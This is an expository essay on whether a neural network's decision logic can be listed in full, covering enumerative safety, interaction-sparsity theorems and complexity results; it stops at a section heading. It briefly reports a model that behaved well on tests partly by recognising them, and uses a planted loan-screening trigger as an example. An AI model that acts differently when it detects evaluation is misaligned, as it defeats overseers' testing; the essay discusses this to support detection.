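# When can a neural network's decision logic be listed in full?

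## What it means to list a network's decision logic in full

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its parameters, which a training procedure adjusts until the program does its task well. Developers design the training procedure but don't write the network's rules by hand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 review by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, reports that in almost all cases developers do not understand the mechanisms that training produces. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out those mechanisms, and its most demanding goal is a complete list of parts that together explain everything the network does.

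The program works in stages called layers. The input is a set of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image or a list of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Roughly, each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its parameters, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums and passes the results on. These intermediate results are called activations, and a unit that computes one this way is called a neuron. Activations change with every input, while parameters stay fixed once training ends. The last layer produces the output, which for a language model is a score for every token that could come next. The network's decision logic is the rule that determines the output from the input, expressed in units that a person or another program can inspect.

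One can always write this rule down in a trivial sense, as a table that gives the network's output for every possible input. For a network with ten on/off inputs, the complete table has 1,024 rows. A language model also has a finite table, because its vocabulary and prompt length are limited. But a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can receive about 10^47 different prompts of just ten tokens. Nobody could fill in that table, and nobody would learn much from it, since no row helps predict another. People disagree about whether there is also a complete list that is short, accurate and feasible to find.

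### Why safety researchers want the whole list

Much useful work doesn't require a full list of a network's decision logic. Sharkey and colleagues point out that an evaluator who monitors a model for one kind of behaviour may only need to understand it on a narrow range of tasks, and that even shallow descriptions of a few components can reveal something worrying.

The demand for completeness comes from negative claims, such as the claim that a model contains no mechanism for deceiving its users. Proving this requires knowing something about every part of the model, whereas one example is enough to prove that such a mechanism exists. Ordinary testing can't prove a negative claim, because it covers finitely many situations and the model may behave differently in the rest. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Google DeepMind's interpretability team, 2025) describes a case where this happened.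 Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behaviour 0% of the time on the company's existing tests, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction linked to that recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%.

The idea that a complete list could support negative claims about a network comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022). The items on the list would be features, which are directions in the activations that each stand for one concept or variable. If researchers could go through all of a model's features, they would have what the paper calls a "universal quantifier" (the logician's "for all") over the basic units of its computation. They might also catch problems that nobody had thought to look for. Elhage and colleagues hope to show that no deception feature takes part in certain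 circuits, where a circuit is a subset of the network's units and connections that carries out one task. Showing this requires knowing how features connect, as well as which features exist. They don't expect a capable model to have no deception feature at all, since a model that represents the world will represent its unsavoury parts too.

The obstacle to a full list is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. If every feature had its own neuron, one could list the features by examining each neuron. When directions overlap, researchers can't find one feature, remove its direction and move on to the next, because that direction also carries parts of other features. A full list would also have to include many very rare features. Elhage and colleagues note, for example, that language models have information about several of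 their paper's authors, who presumably come up in far fewer than one in a million tokens.

*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) explains what such a list would be for. Safety requires claims like "a model will never lie", whereas machine learning normally deals in averages over a known range of data. A complete set of features might give researchers something to enumerate in place of "all model behavior", though Olah called this idea vague and highly speculative. It became known as "enumerative safety". *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham and colleagues, 2023) describes it as an ambitious dream of the field, in which a complete list of a model's features would explain its computations and thereby guarantee that it will not do dangerous things. Sharkey and colleagues give a more modest version, which still depends on identifying every component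 of a model. Even basic descriptions of those components might then let researchers see that none relates to bioweapons, and so predict that the model probably can't teach anyone to make them.

The DeepMind team, among the best placed to pursue near-complete reverse-engineering, has stopped pursuing it. The team writes that the goal still feels far out of reach, though it does not rule it out. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) presented the team's move to work that it can check on today's models. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) defends the old goal while granting that full understanding might not be possible. A commenter on Gao's essay raised what looks like the hardest problem, which is that answering even one question about a model perfectly requires arguing that no hidden structure anywhere in it would overturn the answer.

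### The same question from the outside

A group led by Quanshi Zhang at Shanghai Jiao Tong University came to a similar-sounding question through game theory, without examining the network's internals. In *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2021) divide an input into n parts, such as the words of a sentence or the patches of an image. They create a masked input by replacing some of the parts with a neutral baseline value, such as an average. Each part is either present or masked, so n parts give 2^n masked inputs, and a researcher can run the network on each and record the output.

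The group's unit is the interaction, an effect on the output that belongs to a set of parts jointly and to no smaller set. In the sentence "sit down and take it easy", the words "take", "it" and "easy" together mean "calm down", and masking any one of them removes that effect. For a set S of parts, the effect is

I(S) = Σ over all T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(x_T),

where v(x_T) is the output when only the parts in T remain. Suppose a network that scores sentiment gives 0 to a fully masked phrase, −1 to "not" alone, −3 to "bad" alone and +2 to "not bad". The single words then have effects of −1 and −3, and the pair has an effect of 2 + 1 + 3 = +6.

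Ren, Li and colleagues prove that the full set of 2^n effects exactly reproduces the network's output on every masked input. This holds for any function, even a table of random numbers, because it only converts 2^n outputs into 2^n effects. The important finding is empirical. Most of the effects were close to zero, and for most of the networks they tried, 10 to 100 interactions approximated the output well. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) then proved conditions under which the list has to be short. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026) examines whether sparse symbolic patterns can explain a network's inference logic both "exhaustively and concisely", where "sparse" means that few of the many possible units have an effect above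 some threshold.

Zhang and colleagues say that their interactions are properties of the network as a whole, not of particular neurons or circuits. They also acknowledge that the interactions are a projection of the network's behaviour and not fully equivalent to the function it computes. So a list could be complete in their sense without showing whether a deception feature feeds some circuit.

### What a claim of completeness has to fix

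In *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius Discuss Interpretability*, a forum dialogue, the sceptic Charbel-Raphaël objected that enumerating features for safety is "very poorly specified". That seems right for the proposal as it stood, and it suggests that anyone who claims to have listed a network's logic, or to be able to, needs to say what the unit is, which inputs the list covers, how much error they allow and how much work it takes to find the list. The two programmes differ greatly on these points.

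| | Features (Elhage and colleagues; Olah) | Interactions (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A direction in the activations | A set of input parts with a joint effect |
| Inputs covered | Everything the model could receive | The 2^n masked versions of one input |
| Error allowed | None stated | A fixed tolerance on every masked input |
| Cost | Unknown; depends on undoing superposition | Up to 2^n runs of the network per input |

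Error is the easiest of these to overlook. One can bound it on every input or average it across inputs, but an average can hide large errors on some of them. Zhang and colleagues do both. When they fit their interactions, they require the total to stay close to the network's output on every masked input, within 2% of the average gap between the output on a whole input and the output with everything masked. When they then keep only the 100 largest interactions, they report an average measure, an R² (share of variance explained) of 0.997. For feature lists, it is less clear how much error is acceptable. The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, models trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, and measured how much error the rewriting introduced. The error fell, but the team could not say what a lower, still non-zero error meant or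 how low it needed to be. Gao reports that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures researchers have devised, so researchers use weaker ones.

An invented example shows why all four matter. A bank uses a network to screen loan applications on a form with 20 yes/no boxes, which makes 1,048,576 possible forms. The network outputs "approve" whenever the applicant has a steady income and no past default. It also outputs "approve" whenever ten of the other boxes, none of them relevant to credit, match one exact pattern, because somebody planted that trigger in the training data. An analyst tries a few hundred random forms and produces a list with one entry: income AND no default. The unit is clear, and the list applies to every form and took little work to produce. Its R² over all possible forms is 0.996, which is excellent as an average measure. But the list is wrong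 on 768 forms, so it fails if the bank needs the right answer on every form, and those 768 are the ones the bank would most want to know about. An R² that high can't rule out a trigger, though this example gives no reason to think the networks Zhang and colleagues studied contain one.

Adding the trigger as a second entry makes the list exact. Now suppose the form has 200 boxes and the trigger involves 60 of them. A two-entry list that is exact on every form still exists, but it is now impractical to find by testing random forms. Someone who could only do that would need about 10^18 attempts, on average, to hit the trigger once. Reading the parameters might reveal the trigger much sooner, which is a large part of the case for studying a network's internals.

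The number of network runs required also limits the masking approach, even when the input has few parts. Ten parts need 1,024 runs. Zhang and colleagues originally cut their images into 25 blocks, which would have required about 33.5 million runs per image. They judged that intractable for one of their experiments and merged the blocks into 13 parts.

### Local lists and global lists

The bank's list can also fail on coverage. Masking an ordinary application means changing any of its yes answers to no. If the trigger requires a yes where the applicant answered no, none of the masked versions will match it. A list of interactions for this application could be short, take little compute and match the network exactly on every masked version, yet omit the trigger entirely.

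A local list covers the masked versions of a single input, while a global list covers every input the network could receive. Everything Zhang's group proves about matching the network's outputs concerns local lists, and Ren, Li and colleagues acknowledge that different inputs mainly trigger different interactions. For example, the pixels that form the head in a picture of a cat may have a large joint effect, while the same pixel positions in a picture of a bus have almost none. Some lists fall between local and global, covering a family of inputs such as all prompts that pose the same kind of question.

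In the small networks that Elhage and colleagues studied, features that tend to occur together often lie at right angles, without overlapping, so one could hope to understand a model one narrow slice of data at a time. They doubted that this would be enough for safety, which needs an account that holds for all the data a model normally sees and also for data unlike it.

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes how far this has got with language models. Researchers can draw an attribution graph, which traces why a model behaved as it did on one example. To reason about the model in general, they would need the connections between features across all inputs. But in superposition features overlap, and some of the connections between them exist only because of the overlap. These "interference weights" affect the output but don't benefit the model. Researchers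 can't simply discard the small connections, because some spurious connections are as large as real ones. The principled ways to separate them involve every pair of features, which means 10^14 pairs for ten million features. Olah and colleagues already train dictionaries with tens of millions of features, and worry that they will ultimately need billions. They suspect that alignment work can ignore the interference, though they are not fully convinced, and they think global analysis may be possible only if the interference can be ignored.

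## Proofs that few input interactions are enough

Quanshi Zhang's team has proved several theorems about how short a local list, which covers the masked versions of one input, can be. The lists use a unit from game theory called the "dividend". In 1963 the economist John Harsanyi found a way to split what a group of players earns together into dividends, one for each possible subgroup. A subgroup's dividend is whatever it earns beyond the dividends of all the smaller subgroups inside it. Zhang's team treats the parts of an input as the players and the network's output as the earnings.

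### Calculating the interactions

The interaction I(S) introduced earlier is this dividend. It is the sum of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · u(T) over all subsets T of S. Here u(T) = v(x_T) − v(x_∅) is the change in output when an analyst restores only the parts in T to the fully masked input.

The interaction for a single part is the change that part causes on its own. For a pair, it is the change the two parts cause together minus the change each causes alone. For three parts, it is the change all three cause together, minus the joint change for each pair, plus the change each part causes alone. The single changes are added back once because subtracting the pairs removed each of them twice.

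Suppose a network scores the sentiment of the phrase "not bad film", and the word "film" never makes any difference to the score.

| Parts kept | Output | Interaction of exactly these parts |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | |
| not | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| bad | −2 | −2 |
| film | 0 | 0 |
| not, bad | 1 | +3.5 |
| not, film | −0.5 | 0 |
| bad, film | −2 | 0 |
| not, bad, film | 1 | 0 |

The interaction between "not" and "bad" is 1 − (−0.5) − (−2) = +3.5. The interaction among all three words is 1 − (1 − 0.5 − 2) + (−0.5 − 2 + 0) = 0. Only three of the seven interactions are nonzero, and they form a small rule in which "not" and "bad" each lower the score, but their interaction raises it by more than the two words lower it in total.

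A list like this holds more information than the importance scores that many explanation tools produce. Ren, Gao and colleagues show that the Shapley value, the best-known such score, comes from dividing each interaction equally among its members. In this example, "not" would get −0.5 + 1.75 = 1.25 and "bad" would get −2 + 1.75 = −0.25. Someone who saw only those two scores might conclude that "not" is a positive word.

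### Why the full list always matches

To recover the output for any masked input, one adds up the interactions whose parts are all present:

v(x_S) = v(x_∅) + Σ over all non-empty T ⊆ S of I(T).

With all three words present, the sum is −0.5 − 2 + 3.5 = 1, which is right. With "not" masked, only the −2 for "bad" remains, which is also right.

To prove this, we substitute the definition of I(T) into the sum and collect the terms that contain u(L), for a given set L inside S. u(L) appears once for every set T that lies between L and S, with a plus or minus sign depending on the size of T. If S has d parts that L lacks, the signs add up to C(d,0) − C(d,1) + C(d,2) − …, where C(d,j) is the number of ways to choose j things from d. That sum equals (1 − 1)^d, which is zero unless d = 0, so every term cancels except u(S).

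This proof does not involve neural networks. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) gives the same formula under its older name, the Möbius transform, which it credits to a 1964 paper by Gian-Carlo Rota. For example, with two on/off variables and outputs α, β, γ and δ, the transform gives the effects α, β − α, γ − α and δ − β − γ + α. The four outputs can be recovered from these effects, and no other set of effects would match every masked output.

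So an exact match is not evidence of anything about a network. But for a table of random numbers, practically every interaction would be nonzero, and the list would be as long as the table. The only empirical claim is that few interactions are large. Outside Zhang's group, *Learning to Understand* (2024) also relies on this claim, since its method for computing the transform is fast only when the function has few interactions and each involves few parts.

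The list also depends on how the input is masked. In *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2024) replace an image part with its average value across all the images and a word with a special token, and they acknowledge that such choices can introduce some bias. A different replacement gives different masked outputs, and so a different list that matches those outputs just as exactly.

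### OR interactions

A Harsanyi interaction is an AND, so it contributes its effect only if all its parts are present. Some simple rules take several ANDs to express. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, use the sentence "I think this movie is boring and disappointing", where either adjective is enough to make the review negative. If the output drops by 2 when at least one of them is present, the AND list needs three entries: −2 for "boring", −2 for "disappointing", and +2 for the pair, which is there only to correct the double counting.

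The AND list gets much longer with more parts. If a network recognises sky whenever at least one of ten patches is blue, the list has an entry for every non-empty subset of the patches. These 1,023 entries are equal in magnitude, positive for odd-sized subsets and negative for even-sized ones.

Li and Zhang therefore add OR interactions, which contribute their effect if any of their parts is present. Where N is the set of all parts, the OR interaction of a non-empty set S is

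I_or(S) = −Σ over all T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(x_{N∖T}).

Here the analyst masks the parts in T and keeps the rest, the reverse of the AND formula. For the two adjectives, the formula gives the pair −(−2 + 2 + 2 + 0) = −2 and each single word zero, so one entry replaces three. The ten blue patches also need only one entry.

Since a real network may use both kinds of rule, Li and Zhang split the output on each masked input into one part explained by AND interactions and another explained by OR interactions. They choose the split that minimizes the sum of the absolute effects, which pushes many effects to zero. They also allow a small error on each masked input and suggest limiting it to 5% of the gap between the output on the whole input and the output on the fully masked one. Later papers from the group use 4% or 2%.

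The shorter list is no longer unique. With ten parts, there are 1,024 outputs to match and about twice as many effects to match them with. For example, a single part can be listed as an AND or an OR, since the two mean the same thing when there is only one part. An AND-OR list therefore partly reflects the analyst's preference for short lists. That preference can't produce a short list for every function, because the list still has to match every masked output to within the tolerance, but the particular entries are less certain than in an AND-only list.

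### The 2023 theorem

Ren, Gao and colleagues set out to prove, using three assumptions, that a network's AND interactions must be sparse if the network behaves sensibly on masked inputs.

The first is that no interaction involves more than M parts, where M is smaller than n. A stronger version, for smooth functions, is that all of the network's derivatives above order M are zero. The stronger version implies the weaker one because an interaction equals the sum of the terms in the network's Taylor expansion that involve exactly the parts in that interaction. For example, a polynomial of degree 3 can't have an interaction among four parts.

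Let ū(m) be the average of the output u over all masked inputs that keep exactly m parts. Ren and colleagues assume monotonicity, which means that ū(m) never falls as m increases. Restoring one particular part may still lower the output.

Finally, they assume a polynomial floor, so that the average output doesn't collapse when parts go missing. For any m′ ≤ m,

ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)^p · ū(m),

where p is a positive constant. If p = 1, keeping half the parts preserves at least half of the average effect. The figure is about 35% for p = 1.5 and 0.1% for p = 10. The theorem puts no limit on p, which the researchers measured at about 0.9 to 1.5 in three language models.

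The proof first bounds the averages. Setting m′ = 1 in the floor gives ū(m) ≤ m^p · ū(1), and monotonicity gives ū(m) ≥ 0 because ū(0) = 0 by definition. So every average lies between 0 and n^p · ū(1).

The next step connects the averages to the interactions. Let A(k) be the sum of all the interactions of order k. A random mask that keeps m of the n parts has a probability of C(m,k)/C(n,k) of keeping any given set of k parts, so

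ū(m) = Σ from k = 1 to M of [C(m,k)/C(n,k)] · A(k).

In the film example, A(1) = −2.5 and A(2) = +3.5. A mask that keeps two words has a two-in-three chance of keeping any given word and a one-in-three chance of keeping any given pair. The formula gives −1.67 + 1.17 = −0.5, which is the average of 1, −0.5 and −2. Ren and colleagues use this relation to show that limits on the averages imply limits on the totals. Each A(k) grows roughly like n^(p+δ) times ū(1), where δ is a correction to the exponent.

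To get from totals to a count, they need to know how far positive and negative interactions cancel. They define η(k) as the sum of the order-k interactions divided by the sum of their absolute values. It is 1 or −1 if they all have the same sign and 0 if they cancel completely. The total strength of the order-k interactions is then |A(k)|/|η(k)|, and every interaction of size τ or more uses up at least τ of that total. The number of such interactions is therefore at most

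|A(k)| / (τ · |η(k)|), or roughly ū(1) · n^(p+δ) / (τ · |η(k)|).

For a fixed p, δ and η this grows as a power of n, while the number of possible interactions grows as 2^n.

The bound does not directly limit the error from leaving out the interactions below τ, and hundreds of small effects could add up to a large one. Ren and colleagues reply that most of these interactions are probably exactly zero. An interaction among many parts is a sum of many outputs with alternating signs, and it would be a strange coincidence if these nearly cancelled without cancelling exactly. This argument is plausible for trained networks, but it isn't part of the proof.

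### What each assumption contributes

The proof relies least on monotonicity, using it only to show that the averages aren't negative. In the film example, some averages are negative: they are 0, −0.83, −0.5 and 1, so the score falls at first as words appear. Yet its list has only three entries. A network that outputs 1 when all ten of its parts are present and 0 otherwise violates the floor for every value of p, and its list has a single entry. A network can therefore have a short list without meeting the conditions. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), which still cites the 2023 theorem as the basis for sparsity in language models, rightly calls them sufficient.

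According to *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026), the floor is meant to rule out networks whose output comes mainly from a dense mass of very high-order interactions. It can't do this without the cap. The sky detector with its ten blue patches, for example, reaches its full average output as soon as one patch is visible and stays there. It therefore satisfies monotonicity and the floor for any p, and only the cap excludes it. All 1,023 of its AND interactions are nonzero and equally large, and those of the same order have the same sign, so they don't cancel one another.

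A cap on the order of interactions is enough by itself to make the length of the list polynomial in the number of input parts. If no interaction involves more than three parts, an input with 100 parts has at most 100 + 4,950 + 161,700 = 166,750 interactions, compared with about 10^30 subsets. For n parts and a cap of M, the maximum number of interactions grows like n^M. The rest of the theorem lowers the exponent from M to p + δ. That can be a big improvement, but it is a much weaker result than deriving sparsity from good behaviour on masked inputs.

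When M is close to n, however, the cap excludes almost nothing. Ren and colleagues compared their bound with real counts for language models using ten parts and M = 9, which rules out only one of the 1,023 possible interactions. Whether the bound is small then depends on p, δ and η. The theorem's limit on δ depends on a quantity λ, a weighted mix of the leading coefficients of the totals. This limit rises as λ shrinks, and the proof shows that λ isn't zero but not how far from zero it is.

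The group has also reported quite different exponents for the bound. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives 1.9 to 2.2, whereas *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (2024) gives 0.9 to 1.2. The difference is tolerable when the number of parts, n, is ten, but when n is 100, n raised to the exponent is about 60 to 250 on the lower figures and about 6,000 to 25,000 on the higher ones.

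Ren, Gao and colleagues defend the cap with the example of an interaction among 100 parts, which would vanish if someone masked any one of them. They regard such an elaborate pattern as overfitting, which a network wouldn't commonly learn. This seems right for ordinary training, but it is less reassuring about a trigger that somebody planted on purpose, because a trigger that requires many words to appear together is an interaction of this kind. Anyone who assumes the cap has already assumed that there are no such long triggers, so they can't cite the theorem as evidence of that.

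Capping the order of interactions doesn't make the list easy to reason with, either. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) proves that even when the cap is a small constant, finding the smallest set of input values that guarantees a model's output belongs to a class of problems thought to be harder than NP-complete ones.

### The 2026 version

The 2023 theorem covers only AND interactions. Ren, Zhang and colleagues argued that it extends to OR interactions, because swapping the masked and unmasked states of every part turns an OR into an AND. The swap is valid, but the theorem's conditions then have to hold for the swapped network. The original floor requires that a few visible parts preserve a fair share of the output. After the swap, it instead requires that masking a few parts already loses a fair share of it. Cheng and colleagues, from the same group, wrote in 2024 that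 nobody had yet proved sparsity for AND and OR interactions used together. They called the existing result a partial proof and said it was still hard to check strictly whether a real network meets the conditions.

Zhang and colleagues address the first of these gaps in their August 2026 paper. They drop the cap and the polynomial floor, and treat both kinds of interaction at once. Let v̄(k) be the average output with k parts visible, on a scale where the fully masked input gives 0 and the output on the whole input stays below 1. They keep monotonicity, so v̄(k) has to rise with k. Their other criterion is smoothness:

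|v̄(k+2) − 2v̄(k+1) + v̄(k)| ≤ C/n.

This limits how much the average gain from adding a part can change from one step to the next. With ten parts and C = 1, if the fourth part adds 0.1 on average, the fifth must add between 0 and 0.2 on average.

The new bound on the number of interactions with an effect above ε is M/(ηε). This M has nothing to do with the maximum order in the 2023 theorem, so it is clearer to call it B and write the bound as

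B / (ηε).

For each order, the AND interactions have one total and the OR interactions have another. B is the smallest sum of the absolute values of these totals that can reproduce the whole curve of averages to within ε. The cancellation factor η now covers all orders together. It is the sum of the absolute totals divided by the sum of the absolute values of the individual interactions. Dividing B by η gives a total strength, and dividing that by ε gives a limit on the number of interactions, as in the earlier proof. If B were 1.5, η 0.3 and ε 0.02, the limit would be 250 interactions, compared with about 2,000 possible AND and OR interactions for ten parts.

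Zhang and colleagues have a bound for any given curve, but there is no general formula for how large B can get. To show how large it typically is, they draw 10,000 random curves that satisfy the two criteria for each choice of n, C and ε, calculate B for each curve and report the 95th percentile. They take their range for C from values measured in real networks. B exceeds the reported figure for one in twenty of the random curves, and the curves of real networks may not resemble the random ones.

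### What the averages leave open

Both theorems depend on η, but neither derives it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and measure it instead. η was above 0.1 for more than 96.6% of inputs in their language models (mean 0.376) and more than 86.9% in their image networks (mean 0.247). An η of 0.1 makes the bound ten times as large as it would be with no cancellation.

The difficulty is that the assumptions about masked inputs concern averages, which determine only the total of the interactions of each order. If one pair of words has an interaction of +3 and another has −3, the two cancel in every average, and a thousand such cancellations would also leave the averages unchanged.

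An invented network meets the conditions below, yet 520 of its 1,023 AND interactions are nonzero. Its input has ten parts, and its output is 0.1 for each part present, with one adjustment. When part 1 is present and part 2 is masked, the network adds 0.2 if an even number of the other eight parts are present and subtracts 0.2 if the number is odd. When part 2 is present and part 1 is masked, it does the opposite. Each masked input of the first kind can be paired with one of the second kind that has the same number of parts present, so the adjustments cancel in every average, and the averages rise in a straight line. The network therefore satisfies monotonicity, the floor with p = 1 and smoothness with C = 0. It also satisfies the cap with M = 9, because no nonzero interaction contains both part 1 and part 2. The largest interaction has a size of 51.2, although the output always stays between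 −0.1 and 1.1.

The 2023 theorem holds for this network, but its bound is infinite because the interactions above order 1 cancel exactly, making η(k) zero. Ren, Gao and colleagues discuss this case and note that their bound stays well below the number of possible interactions unless η(k) is exponentially small. There is no reason to think that ordinary training produces networks like the invented one, and the measured values of η suggest that it usually doesn't. But good average behaviour on masked inputs doesn't guarantee a short list.

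This limits the practical use of the theorems. Ren and colleagues suggest estimating the averages from a sample of masks at each size, which takes far fewer than 2^n runs. Measuring η, however, requires the sum of the absolute values of all the interactions, and anyone who has calculated every interaction can count the large ones directly. For inputs small enough to enumerate, the theorems help explain why the count is low. For a long prompt, where an advance guarantee would be most useful, one has to assume that η is similar to the values measured on short prompts.

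### Networks with no short list

Ren, Gao and colleagues describe several situations in which interactions are not sparse, including when the network's outputs are noisy. An interaction among k parts adds and subtracts 2^k outputs, so if each output contains a small independent error, the variance of the error in the interaction is 2^k times as large. For an interaction among ten parts, the typical error is 32 times the error in a single output. A trained network usually gives the same output for the same input, so in practice the noise would be small irregularities in its responses to odd-looking masked inputs. The group's remedy is the error tolerance from Li and Zhang's method, which makes the fit ignore such irregularities, along with real effects of the same size.

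Periodic functions are another exception. If the output is the sine of the sum of the inputs, it can rise and fall repeatedly as parts appear, which breaks monotonicity, and it has interactions at every order, which breaks the cap. Wide OR relations, like the one in the sky detector, also break the cap. The researchers consider these less of a problem because one can treat the whole relation as a single concept and remove it before calculating the remaining interactions.

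Parity is the most instructive exception. Suppose a network outputs 1 if an odd number of parts are present and 0 if the number is even. Each single part has an interaction of 1. A pair has 0 − 1 − 1 = −2, and three parts have 1 − (0 + 0 + 0) + (1 + 1 + 1) = 4. In general, an interaction of order k has size 2^(k−1), so none is zero, and with ten parts they range in size from 1 to 512. All interactions of a given order have the same sign, so they don't cancel one another. The problem is that the averages alternate between 0 and 1 as parts are added. OR interactions don't help, because swapping the masked and unmasked parts of a parity function gives another parity function.

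Ren and colleagues also trained a small network on a version of this task, determining whether a string of ten binary digits contained an odd number of ones. The network had three layers of 100 neurons each and reached 100% accuracy on its 1,000 training examples. Its value of p was between about 9.9 and 19.7, compared with the 0.9 to 1.5 they had found in language models.

They consider parity untypical of classification because it has "no inference patterns". It is unlike recognising a dog, where a few visible patches already provide some evidence. But parity does have a very short pattern, since a program can compute it by flipping a single bit each time it comes to a part that is present. The list of interactions is long because AND is the wrong unit for this rule. The same network needs only a constant and one other entry when described by its Fourier coefficients, which are the weights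 that express a function as a sum of parities.

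## Results showing that full enumeration is intractable in the worst case

The theorems about short lists all depend on assumptions about how the network behaves. Complexity theory measures how much work a method needs to succeed on every network, without such assumptions. A method counts as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Running a network on all 2^n masked inputs does not meet this standard.

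A problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every problem in NP. It is #P-hard if such a method would give a polynomial-time way to count the solutions to any problem in NP, which is more than finding out whether one exists. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard or #P-hard problem, and most computer scientists think there isn't one.

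The class coNP, which is related to NP, covers claims that a single counterexample would refute, such as "no input makes this network answer yes". Another related class, Σ₂ᵖ, covers questions like "is there a short explanation that holds for every input?", where even checking a proposed answer can be hard. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as any problem in it.

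### Questions about a single decision

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares three kinds of model with yes/no inputs and a yes/no output. A decision tree tests one input at a time, branching on each result until it reaches an output. A single neuron outputs yes if a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold. A multilayer network stacks many neurons in layers. Some of the paper's questions concern a sufficient reason, which is a set of input values that fixes the output whatever the other inputs are. If a bank rejects everyone with a past default, the default alone is a sufficient reason for a rejection.

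| Question | Decision tree | Single neuron | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change to the input that flips the answer? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Is this set of values a sufficient reason? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest give a yes? | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

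The multilayer network is never easier than the other two. The question about checking a reason matters most to people who receive explanations from others. Even when a developer gives them a finished explanation, they have no method of confirming it that is fast on every network.

To prove that a problem is NP-hard, one shows that a problem already known to be NP-hard can be efficiently translated into it. Barceló and colleagues do this for the problem of finding the smallest change to an input that flips a network's answer. They start from the vertex cover problem, which is like finding the smallest number of guards a museum can post at its corridor junctions so that every corridor has a guard at one or both ends. A slightly simplified version of their proof follows.

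1. Give the network one input per junction, which is 1 if a guard stands there and 0 if not.
2. Add one hidden neuron per corridor. For a corridor between junctions u and v, it computes max(0, 1 − x_u − x_v), which is 1 if neither end has a guard and 0 otherwise.
3. Make the network answer yes if all of these neurons are at 0, and no otherwise.
4. Start from the input with no guards at all, for which the answer is no.
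5. Ask for the smallest number of inputs that one has to change to get a yes. This is the smallest number of guards.

Suppose five junctions, A to E, form a ring with five corridors. Guards at A and C leave the corridor between D and E unwatched, so the network outputs no. Adding a guard at D changes the output to yes. No two guards are enough, so starting with no guards, the smallest change that produces a yes is adding three. Building such a network is fast even for an enormous museum, so a method that quickly found the smallest change for every network would also quickly solve vertex cover, and therefore every problem in NP.

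Decision trees are easier to analyze than multilayer networks in every row of the table, but one of the four questions, finding the smallest sufficient reason, is NP-hard even for them. A complete list of rules can therefore still leave a question about the model hard to answer, because a decision tree is already such a list. Each path from the top to a verdict is a rule, and together the rules cover every input.

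In *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability*, Arenas, Baez and colleagues (2021) studied this more generally using FOIL, a logical language in which a user can ask, for instance, whether a bank's model would ever lend to a married person without children. Questions like this one, which ask only whether a certain kind of input exists, can be answered quickly for decision trees. But the researchers also found a simple, fixed FOIL question that is intractable for decision trees and for a related kind of diagram in which branches can rejoin. So an auditor with a complete, exact and readable list may still have no quick way to answer some natural questions about it.

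According to *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), one can quickly find a sufficient reason from which nothing can be dropped when the model is a decision tree. The task becomes NP-hard if the reason only has to fix the answer with a certain probability.

### Listing the regions of the input space

When inputs are numbers rather than yes/no values, a global list could instead consist of linear formulas. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever their weighted sum is negative. Such a network divides the input space into regions, and within each region its output follows a single linear formula. A list of the regions and their formulas would describe the network exactly, but a network with ten inputs and a single hidden layer of 1,000 neurons can have more than 10^23 regions.

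Even the length of this list is hard to compute. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six definitions of a region in the literature and proved that counting regions is #P-hard under all of them, even with one hidden layer. With one hidden layer, a fast method can check whether there is more than one region. With two or more, this check is NP-hard, and no fast method can estimate the count even to within an exponential factor, unless common conjectures are false.

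An auditor might care only about where a safety property holds, such as the output never falling below zero. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) shows that listing all the safe regions is #P-hard, because adding up their sizes amounts to counting the safe inputs, which was already known to be #P-hard. No deterministic polynomial-time method can even approximate the total to within a constant factor unless P = NP.

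Marzari and colleagues therefore offer a probabilistic guarantee instead. Their method samples n points from a box of inputs. If all of them are safe, then with confidence 1 − R^n at least a fraction R of the box is safe. If the results are mixed, the method splits the box and repeats the test on each piece. For example, 4,603 safe samples give 99% confidence that at least 99.9% of a box is safe. That may be enough for ordinary errors, but the trigger in the invented bank example affected only about 0.07% of the possible forms, so it would fit into the remaining 0.1%.

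### Finding circuits

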